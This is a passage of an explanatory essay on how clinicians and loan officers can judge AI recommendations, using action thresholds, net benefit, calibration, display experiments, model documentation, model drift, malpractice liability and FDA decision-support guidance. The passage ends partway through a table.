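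Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more directly for validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (The Lancet Digital Health). As Lack and colleagues summarise it, current explanation methods may not provide transparency, build trust or identify bias in individual decisions, and they should not replace rigorous testing. The odds test supports much of this, because testing establishes that the odds are 4 to 1, and a saliency map that looks the same for right and wrong answers does not change them.

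But validation alone gives the same odds of error for every patient in a group. Testers should divide patients into smaller groups where they can, but eventually each group will have too few cases to test. The surgeon still has to decide whether this recommendation is one of the wrong ones. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a model, make the clinician and model more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. The experiments on clinicians give some support to the claim about accuracy, but little to the idea that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, which is what the surgeon needs.

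Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, rather than unexplained models or approximate explanations. In her view, any explanation that always matched a complicated model could replace it, and one that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong about what the model does. With a short points-based score, a loan officer can see that an employment gap added three points, and can subtract them if the applicant spent the gap in training.

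Simple models may be only slightly less accurate than complex ones on tables of data such as patient records or credit files, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Magouliotis and colleagues cite a broad review that found no consistent advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. In a British registry of 227,087 heart operations, the best machine-learning model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 83% of the time, compared with 82% for EuroSCORE II. A hospital might reasonably give up one percentage point for a score that its surgeons can work through themselves.

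Answers based on images are harder to explain, because a list of points for individual pixels would mean nothing to a surgeon. A model can instead classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of its training images, so that the comparisons it uses to reach its answer also explain it. The fetal-age model that Nicolson and colleagues tested explained its estimates this way, but the explanations did not clearly help the sonographers judge when to rely on it.

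## How should a model's error record count, and does showing it help?

An expert who knows how often a model is wrong still has to decide how sure to be before acting, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Following a recommendation that is probably wrong can make sense if acting needlessly would do little harm.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is needed, *C* the harm of acting when it isn't, and *B* the benefit of acting when it is. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging this gives the rule to act when

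*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*C*), which shows that only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

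### An alert after surgery

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns of leaks after bowel surgery, and 5% of patients have one. The software raises an alert for 85% of patients with a leak (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those without a leak (its specificity). These are the results for 2,000 patients.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
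| **No leak** | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | 275 | 1,725 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 275 alerts (about 31%) are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because far more patients have no leak than have one.

Whether 31% is enough depends on what the surgeon would do next. If a needless scan does a quarter as much harm as a needed scan does good, *C*:*B* is 1:4 and the threshold is 20%, so the surgeon should order the scan. A needless reoperation does much more harm than a needless scan. If *C*:*B* for reoperation is 3:4, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%, and the alert alone doesn't justify operating again.

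The surgeon doesn't need exact values for *C* and *B*. The odds that an alert is true are 85 to 190, so an alert justifies any action whose harm when needless is less than about 45% of its benefit when needed. A reoperation requires only modest extra evidence, since a scan result 1.7 times as common in patients with a leak as in those without would pass the threshold.

The software is right about 1,795 of the 2,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. Software that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right about 1,900 of them, or 95%. A measure called net benefit avoids this problem by multiplying the number of false alarms by *C*/*B* and subtracting the result from the number of true alerts. For scans, the net benefit is 85 − 190 × 1/4 = 37.5, which is as good as finding 37.5 leaks without any false alarms. Scanning everyone would score 100 − 1,900 × 1/4 = −375, and scanning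 nobody would score 0. For reoperations, acting on every alert would score 85 − 190 × 3/4 = −57.5, which is worse than ignoring the software.

An error record is therefore most useful for comparing courses of action, since a hospital that looked only at accuracy could easily buy the wrong model. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, calculates net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 50% and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one.

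### Putting numbers on harm

The formula is simple, but *C* and *B* are hard to measure. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students with health care experience to list the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share given to the harms of acting needlessly is the threshold. The method needs no separate list of benefits, because missing a benefit counts as a harm of failing to act.

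The four groups' final thresholds for treating tuberculosis as drug-resistant were all between 50% and 53%. Their thresholds for switching HIV patients to a second treatment differed more, at 24% in one group and about 42% in the other. The students also seemed to act on weaker evidence than their own weighing called for, since their choices about individual tuberculosis patients described on paper implied a threshold of about 36%. Neither this threshold nor the groups' higher one for tuberculosis is clearly right, because people may overlook harms when they decide quickly, or give too much weight to a long list of small ones.

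Patients also differ in what they fear, and this can change the threshold a lot. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of blood clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of everyone who takes it. When a treatment aims to prevent the predicted event, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the treatment's harm by the share of events it prevents. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2%/0.8, or a 2.5% risk of a clot. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, it is 5%. The general formula gives the same thresholds if *B* is the benefit minus the harm from side effects. A predicted risk of 4% would therefore justify the drug for the first patient but not the second, even if the prediction were exactly right.

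### A loan that looks safe

Suppose a lender gains 8 when a borrower repays and loses 40 when one defaults. Lending is the action, so *B* is 8 and *C* is 40. The loan officer should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 40/48, or 83.3%, which means the risk of default must be below 16.7%.

The model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 12%. At that risk the lender would make an average profit of 0.88 × 8 − 0.12 × 40 = 2.24, so the loan looks worthwhile. But the applicant runs a restaurant, and restaurants have defaulted 1.5 times as often as the model predicted, so the true risk is about 18%. The average result is then 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 40 = −0.64, a loss, and the officer should decline.

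The model's overall record might not show this. Suppose the lender has as many pharmacies as restaurants among its applicants, and the model gives them all a 12% risk, but only 6% of the pharmacies default. Across both groups the model predicts 12% and 12% default, so it appears perfectly calibrated. Lending to 100 of each would earn 448, while lending only to the 100 pharmacies would earn 512. The officer needs local calibration, meaning that predictions match the observed frequency among similar cases.

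But local records are small. If the lender has made 100 loans to restaurants and 18 defaulted, the true default rate could plausibly be from 12% to 27%. Even 180 defaults in 1,000 loans would leave a range of about 16% to 21%, which still includes the 16.7% limit. A lender that searches for bad segments will also find some by chance. If it divides its borrowers into 20 groups of 100, all with a true risk of 12%, it should expect about one group to have 18 or more defaults.

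A sensible lender would start from the model's prediction and move its estimate towards the segment's own record as the loans accumulate. After 100 restaurant loans, it might estimate the risk at 15%, halfway between the predicted 12% and the recorded 18%, which is low enough to lend. After 1,000, it would move the estimate most of the way to 18% and decline. The officer can't do this without knowing how many past cases the 1.5 is based on.

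### Adding what the expert knows

Experts can adjust a model's estimate for private information by multiplying the odds. The restaurant owner's 18% risk of default is odds of 18 to 82. Suppose the officer learns that the owner has just signed a long catering contract, and that such contracts are half as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay. This halves the odds to 9 to 82, a risk of about 10%, and the loan becomes worth making.

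This works only if the model hasn't already used the information, directly or through something closely related. Suppose a surgeon gets the leak alert for a patient who has a fever, and fever is twice as common in patients with a leak as in those without. Doubling odds of 85 to 190 gives 170 to 190, or 47%, which is above the 43% threshold for operating again. But if the model already uses temperature, the fever may be the reason for the alert. Doubling the odds would then count the fever twice, and the probability of a leak could still be about 31%, which is below the threshold.

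Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating related pieces of information as independent. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, simulate a loan officer who makes this mistake with a model's score and their own impression of applicants, which overlap heavily. As a result, the officer gives too much weight to their own impression. In the simulation, that impression contains no information that the model lacks, so the officer would do best to ignore it.

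Often the overlap is only partial. If the software used the morning's temperature and the surgeon has one from the afternoon, the right adjustment is somewhere between doubling the odds and leaving them alone. No display can calculate that adjustment in every case, but a list of the model's inputs and when they were recorded would show the surgeon which facts are new.

### Showing surgeons how reliable an outline is

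Surgeons ask for displays of a model's certainty, and *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* describes a randomised test of one. Seventy clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery took part online, and 64 finished. Software outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, on video from real operations. The basic version showed only the outline, while the enhanced version added labels showing how reliable the outline was, an explanation of the model and information about earlier publications on it.

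Each clinician marked the sella on six clips, first alone and then with the option of using the software. The clips went from the software's best performance to its worst, except for the last one. After each clip the clinicians rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| | Basic version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust when the AI performed best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Median trust when the AI performed worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
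| Median trust on the last clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Spread of accuracy when the AI was inaccurate | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The enhanced version lowered trust when the AI was at its worst (p = 0.035) but not when it was at its best, as it should if trust is calibrated. However, trust also fell by 1.33 points among clinicians who saw no labels, presumably because they could see that the outline was poor. The labels and background information lowered it by only another two thirds of a point.

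On the last clip, where the AI presumably did better than on the worst one, trust recovered somewhat in both groups but remained lower with the enhanced version (p = 0.019). This difference is harder to interpret, because clinicians who had seen the software's low-confidence labels may have become sensibly cautious or may have distrusted it for too long after an earlier failure.

Whether surgeons trust the model matters less than whether they locate the sella correctly. The researchers scored how well each clinician's marking of the sella overlapped with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The software improved performance, but scores with the enhanced and basic versions did not differ significantly on either the clip where the AI did best or the one where it did worst. On the AI's best clip, senior clinicians scored 0.95 with the enhanced version and 0.90 with the basic one, a difference that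 could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Perhaps the most encouraging result is that clinicians' scores varied less with the enhanced version when the AI was inaccurate. The middle half of the scores covered a range of 0.07, compared with 0.21 with the basic version (p = 0.004). Consistency matters in surgery because each patient depends on one surgeon's judgment rather than the average of 33 clinicians. But this measure leaves out the worst quarter of the markings, which are the most likely to lead to an injury. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the background information, since the same clinicians received both.

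Surgeons have begun to use this kind of software on patients. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* describes the removal of an 11 mm pituitary tumour in May 2026, during which a system analysed the live video to help identify nearby nerves and blood vessels. According to the Pituitary Foundation, the University College London team behind such a system had first tested, among other things, how best to communicate the model's confidence to the surgeon.

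### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that medical software should report a model's reliability on cases like the current one rather than a single overall figure. They cite a study of 272 people in which showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

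For the original experiment in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults through Prolific rather than physicians. Participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, job and education. After 10 practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

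One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions. The remaining groups saw the predictions and one of three figures: the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. For the last figure, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes to sort people into subgroups, and the display showed how often the AI had been right within each subgroup.

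The table gives each group's average score and its odds of following the AI relative to those of people who saw only the predictions. For example, 2.0 means the odds were twice as high. The last two columns cover the AI's eight errors, half of which came with a misleadingly high figure for confidence or for similar cases.

| What participants saw | Score | Right advice | Wrong advice, high figure | Wrong advice, low figure |
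|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | — | — | — |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them somewhat more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, though the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because the figure was the same for every case and so couldn't help them tell right advice from wrong. The other two figures varied from case to case, and people followed the AI more when the figures were high and less when they were low.

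The later summary by Gurney and colleagues is more favourable to showing the AI's record on similar cases than the results justify. People who saw that record scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's confidence. Both groups did significantly better than people without AI, but the similar-cases group was only 2.5 points ahead of people who saw the prediction alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the similar-cases figure were more likely to follow its errors than people who saw no figure, although Gurney and colleagues describe the figure as especially valuable in that situation. The similar-cases group followed those errors less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but Behzad and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant.

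Still, the confidence group averaged 33 correct answers, one more than they would have got by copying the AI, which is rare in research on reliance. This result probably depended on half of the AI's errors having a low confidence figure, a proportion the researchers chose. If nearly all of a model's errors came with high confidence, the same display would do harm. Confidence figures do not always help. In one of the puzzle experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the model's probabilities as well as its prediction did not make people significantly more accurate.

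For doctors, the case for local figures rests mainly on the arithmetic of thresholds. This experiment adds only a little to it, because doctors know much more about their task than these participants did and rarely learn within seconds whether a decision was right.

### A yes or no in place of a score

A designer can also use the error record to set a cut-off and show the expert only whether a case's score is above or below it. This is called coarsening. Although it discards information, Dreyfuss and Hoong found that loan specialists made better decisions with one well-chosen cut-off than with the full score.

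The 149 American loan specialists in the study had worked in the field for 12 years on average. Each judged 50 simplified applications based on real ones to Home Credit, a multinational lender. They earned 10 cents for every correct decision, so refusing someone who would have repaid cost them as much as approving someone who would default. They judged one set of 10 applications without the AI. In the other sets, they saw either the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment or only whether that estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

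| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off beat the full score by 4 points, or about 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. It also saved about three seconds per decision. The other cut-offs did no better than the full score, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82%.

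For an officer who sees only the AI's estimate, the cut-off belongs where approving and refusing have the same expected value. This is the same as the action threshold described earlier. With equal costs it is 50%, and for the lender that gains 8 or loses 40 it is an 83.3% chance of repayment.

The designer might do better by moving the cut-off a little. "Above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%", so it may persuade officers who would otherwise refuse. Moving the cut-off might also help because the officers who follow the message may have seen applications that differ from the rest. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cut-off is close to the simple one if moving it slightly hardly affects who follows the message and those who follow it have fairly typical cases. They argue that both conditions usually hold.

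Coarsening helps because it makes specialists less likely to override the AI in borderline cases. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of repayment and the specialist dislikes the application. A specialist who sees the 60% may give too much weight to their own impression and refuse. One who sees only "above 50%" can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90%, and is more likely to approve. Approving is the better choice because the AI has all the information on the application and more, so the specialist's impression adds nothing.

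Because of that condition, the result applies to the German bankers who saw the same seven facts as their model, but not to the officers in Zhejiang, who can learn something new in a meeting. An officer who knows about the catering contract needs the odds to combine with that knowledge, and "above the limit" could mean an 84% chance of repayment or a 99% chance. An officer shown only a yes or no also can't see poor local calibration. The restaurant owner's 12% risk would appear as an approval, and the officer would have no figure to multiply by 1.5. The lender would have to correct the scores for each segment before applying the cut-off.

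Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, however, in which coarsening the AI's output did not help people recruited through Prolific to check facts. Given the choice, 69 of the 149 specialists preferred the full score, 45 preferred a yes or no, and 35 preferred no AI at all. A statistical model predicted that choosing the cut-off for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but this was not tested.

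Mortgage lenders in the United States already use something similar. Automated systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Whether such categories help presumably depends on the cutoffs between them, as it did in the experiment.

### Written descriptions of a model

Much of a model's error record doesn't change from case to case, and an expert can read it beforehand. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues show why this matters in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished treatment intended to cure them. Some people used it to decide which treatment to give in the first place, and got inadequate recommendations.

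Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts and showed them three ways to describe a model. Google's Model Card is a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance, written mainly for developers. Model Facts is based on the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks, and includes warnings for clinicians about when not to use the model. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for researchers who publish prediction models. The interviewees thought none of the three was enough by itself.

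Most of them wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data, and to know who had been left out and why. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, and found the existing ones vague and easy to miss. They preferred a short description inside the software they already used, with more detail for those who wanted it.

Clinicians had particular trouble with the AUC, the figure developers quote most often. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The AUC wouldn't be enough to decide whether to act, even for clinicians who understood it, because it measures only how well the model ranks cases. If a model underestimates every restaurant's risk by the same factor, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but the loan officer makes loans that lose money. For the leak alert, "31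 of every 100 alerts are true at this hospital" would be much more useful than the AUC.

All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialised centres and had encountered AI tools before, so other clinicians might need more basic information. The interviews also cover what clinicians want to read, but not whether reading it changes their decisions. The pituitary experiment comes closest to testing that, but its participants received confidence labels as well as the description.

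### How an error record goes out of date

An error record describes one version of a model, used on particular people with particular equipment, and any of these can change. Suppose the hospital with the leak alert takes on more difficult operations and its leak rate rises from 5% to 10%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 49% of alerts will be true, enough for an alert alone to justify a reoperation. A vendor could quote the same sensitivity and specificity to a hospital where only 2% of patients have leaks, but there 15% of alerts would be true, too few to justify even a scan.

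New equipment can change a model's sensitivity and specificity. If the hospital buys monitors that give slightly higher readings, more healthy patients may trigger the alert. A fall in specificity from 90% to 80% would double the false alarms to 380 for every 2,000 patients. Only 18% of alerts would then be true, just below the threshold for a scan. The surgeons would probably notice the extra alerts, but not that the right response had changed. The threshold can also change, because it depends on local access to equipment and drugs, as Jacobs and colleagues point out. Each setting therefore has to estimate its own threshold and re-estimate it when conditions change.

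In lending, a change in the economy can change every borrower's risk at once. Upstart (2026), an American lending company that uses AI, publishes an index of how the economy affects defaults on its loans. The index stood at 1.53 on 3 November 2026, so defaults were about 53% higher than the company would expect in a normal economy. It has been above 1.0 since early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024. A model still calibrated to a normal economy would estimate a 12% risk for a borrower whose real risk was about 18%. This is the same mistake as with the restaurants, but it affects the whole market.

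Upstart regularly recalibrates its models to economic conditions, so its predictions can be accurate even when the index is high. But a later recalibration can't help loans it has already made, because their performance depends largely on the risk Upstart assumed when it made them. The index is also an estimate, and Upstart lowered its March 2026 figure from 1.42 to 1.37 within about a month.

Updating a model fixes some errors but makes people's experience of the old version misleading. Suppose a loan officer has learned to multiply the model's risk scores for restaurants by 1.5, and the vendor then corrects the model without telling anyone. A restaurant owner who would have scored 10% now scores 15%, which is accurate and low enough to lend. The officer still multiplies by 1.5, gets 22.5% and turns down a profitable loan. A notice with each update, listing which groups' scores have changed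 and in which direction, would prevent this.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 letter, is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers validating and monitoring models, including those bought from vendors, but sets no enforceable standards, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

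Monitoring is hardest where experts act on the model's advice, because their actions affect the record. If surgeons respond to an early warning by preventing the complication, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. If the lender stops lending to restaurants, it gets no new repayment data on them and can't discover whether their risk has fallen back to 12%. It could find out by continuing to approve a few restaurants at random. At an 18% risk, each of those loans would lose 0.64 on average, which is small compared with the profit of 2.24 the lender would miss on every restaurant it turned away if the risk had fallen.

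## What do law and liability require of the expert?

A radiologist who misses something that an AI flagged may be in more legal danger than one who missed it without AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this on mock jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one that did not mention AI and four that gave different information about it.

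*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports how participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in two cases, one involving the brain and the other lung cancer in the chest. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case. Smaller shares did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

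The error rate matters because a jury sees the one scan on which the AI was right, but not the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed and an AI flags 45 of those 50. If it also flags 12.65% of the other 950, the false alarm rate of one AI used in emergency departments, that adds 120 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of its flags are then false, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right.

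A hospital that records how often its alerts are true could therefore show a jury that record to help defend a doctor who ignored one. The defence would be stronger if the alerts had often been false.

### Following advice to stay out of court

Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. Suppose a missed bleed is four times as bad for the patient as a needless follow-up scan, so that the action threshold for ordering the scan is a 20% risk of a bleed. A radiologist who also fears a lawsuit might treat the missed bleed as 24 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. Patients with a risk between 4% and 20% would then get a scan that is, on average, bad for them, because the radiologist did not want to be on record as having overruled the AI.

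The mock cases all concerned problems that the radiologist missed, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the surgeons' society SAGES, explains that malpractice law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty in similar circumstances. A surgeon who follows a flawed recommendation is therefore negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on mistaken guidelines and diagnostic software, because judges expected them to verify critical information independently.

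It is not obvious what a reasonably prudent surgeon would recognise. In the still-frame experiment, surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong overlays. If most competent surgeons would have accepted a particular wrong overlay, a surgeon who accepted it in the operating theatre would have a good argument that the mistake was not negligent. A court could still decide that surgeons ought to be more careful, and it would be judging a real injury, such as a severed bile duct, rather than a response to a still frame. But experiments like this one could become evidence of what competent surgeons can see.

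Sticking to conventional treatment may not protect a doctor either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public about cases in which an AI recommends departing from the standard of care and the patient is harmed. Respondents blamed clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation at least as much as those who accepted it.

The legal pressure to follow a model is probably stronger when it flags a problem than when it gives an all-clear. A needless scan seldom leads to a lawsuit, so a radiologist has a clear legal reason to act on a flag they doubt, but much less reason to accept an all-clear they doubt. Similarly, a surgeon who injures a patient by cutting tissue that the overlay had coloured red, as unsafe, may have to explain the recording to a jury. If the overlay had wrongly coloured the tissue green, as safe, the surgeon would have little legal protection for following it, since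 the law still expects the surgeon to look.

### Reading the scan twice

Doctors may be able to reduce their legal risk by changing when they look at the AI's output. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a second experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues tested this. The case again involved a brain bleed that the AI had flagged but the doctor missed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

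Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case where a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan. In the first version, the radiologist reviewed the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with about 53% for the one who read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

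The second reading made no difference to the patient in this story. Participants gave the radiologist credit for being careful, which is reasonable because the law judges a doctor's conduct as well as the result. But a hospital could adopt the procedure for its legal benefits without making any diagnoses more accurate. Experiments in which people make their own judgment first have had mixed results, and a radiologist who expects to read each scan again may hurry the first reading.

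The second radiologist in the experiment both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so it isn't clear which of these influenced the participants. If it was the independent opinion, a radiologist could record one and then look again only at scans where the AI disagreed, which would take much less time than reading everything twice. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer and said each practice would have to weigh the time against the lower liability.

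Even after two readings, about half of the participants found the radiologist at fault. The participants were members of the public answering questions about a written case, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Few legal precedents exist so far to show what a jury would decide.

### Who should bear the loss?

Doctors' organisations disagree about how much of this liability doctors should carry. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require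 doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors.

The AMA's best argument concerns errors that doctors can't see, and so couldn't catch even if they feared a lawsuit. An AI may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what it used. It may also misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor knowing.

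Contracts can also move the loss onto doctors. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AMA framework from October 2026 therefore targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses. The framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems.

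In June 2026, the AMA's members adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors, and the AMA considers physician oversight essential. This is in some tension with the proposed protection for doctors. If doctors should have the final say because their judgement protects patients, it is hard to argue that they should have no responsibility when they exercise it badly. The protection would be easier to defend if it covered only errors that a careful doctor could not have noticed.

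According to the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, has taken nearly the opposite view. He told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the doctor solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA believes in shared liability. The case for holding the clinician responsible is that clinicians have examined the patient and can stop a bad recommendation before it does harm. If they bear the loss, they also have a reason to check the recommendation. And an injured patient can bring a claim against one identifiable person without having to work out whether the fault lay in the training data, the software or the hospital's computers.

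But holding clinicians responsible improves their checking only as far as they are able to check. The threat of a lawsuit won't help a surgeon tell a wrong overlay from a right one, and a surgeon who can't may just stop using the overlay. A developer who expects doctors to be held liable for its errors also has less reason to fix them. Johns Hopkins researchers, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, argued that people shift too much responsibility onto human operators because they see them as in control of the technology. They noted that physicians consistently got more of the blame than vendors, health systems or regulators.

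Ehrenfeld suggested holding whoever is best placed to reduce the harm responsible for it. This is a sensible principle, under which the responsible party depends on the error. A surgeon is best placed to notice that an overlay has coloured the bile duct green when the duct is in plain view. The developer is best placed to discover that the overlay fails on inflamed gallbladders, and the hospital to notice that it has been failing more often since new cameras arrived. But a single injury may involve all of these errors, and the patient's lawyer has to prove who did what.

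Hashimoto and colleagues take a position between the AMA and the medical boards. They accept that the surgeon remains the final decision-maker and must meet the standard of care with or without AI. But developers could also be liable for defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn about known limits. Hospitals could be liable for choosing an unsuitable system or neglecting to monitor and update it.

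One proposal is that surgeons should need a certificate to use a particular AI tool. The training would cover the tool's known failures, the limits of its performance and when to override it, because surgeons learn little about rare errors through practice. A surgeon who used the tool without a certificate and didn't tell the patient could breach the rules on informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard. Certification would give surgeons a clear way to show competence, but it wouldn't prove that they can spot a wrong overlay. A practical exam that included some wrong overlays would be better evidence.

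Hashimoto and colleagues argue that surgeons should also tell patients what the AI does, what new risks it brings and how they would override it. A surgeon who doesn't know why an opaque model made a recommendation can't fully explain it to the patient. They warn that a harmed patient could then challenge the consent as well as the treatment.

### The American test of independent review

American law gives developers of some medical software an incentive to explain the software's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current interpretation of this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support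 Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the Act's conditions in other ways.

There are four conditions, and software has to meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
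- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The first condition excludes most of the software that surgeons see while operating. An overlay that marks the bile duct or the pituitary gland analyses an image, as does an AI that detects bleeding on a brain scan, so each is a device however clearly it explains its output. The review test therefore matters mainly for software that works from records, such as a surgical risk calculator.

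Time is the other main limit. The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can pass the review test, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Its 2022 guidance dealt with urgent decisions under the third condition. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that moving them to the fourth leaves the overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

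In one of the FDA's examples, software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help plan the operation, can escape enforcement. In another, software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital, so that staff can step in immediately, remains a device. MySurgeryRisk, which the Florida doctors expected to use weeks before an operation, looks more like the first example, although its status would also depend on the data it uses. An alert for a leak after bowel surgery looks more like the second.

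For software that could qualify, the FDA recommends supplying several kinds of information.

| What the developer supplies | What a doctor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended users and patients | Notice that this patient is outside the group |
| Required inputs, with their relevance and quality | Find a test result that is out of date or wrong |
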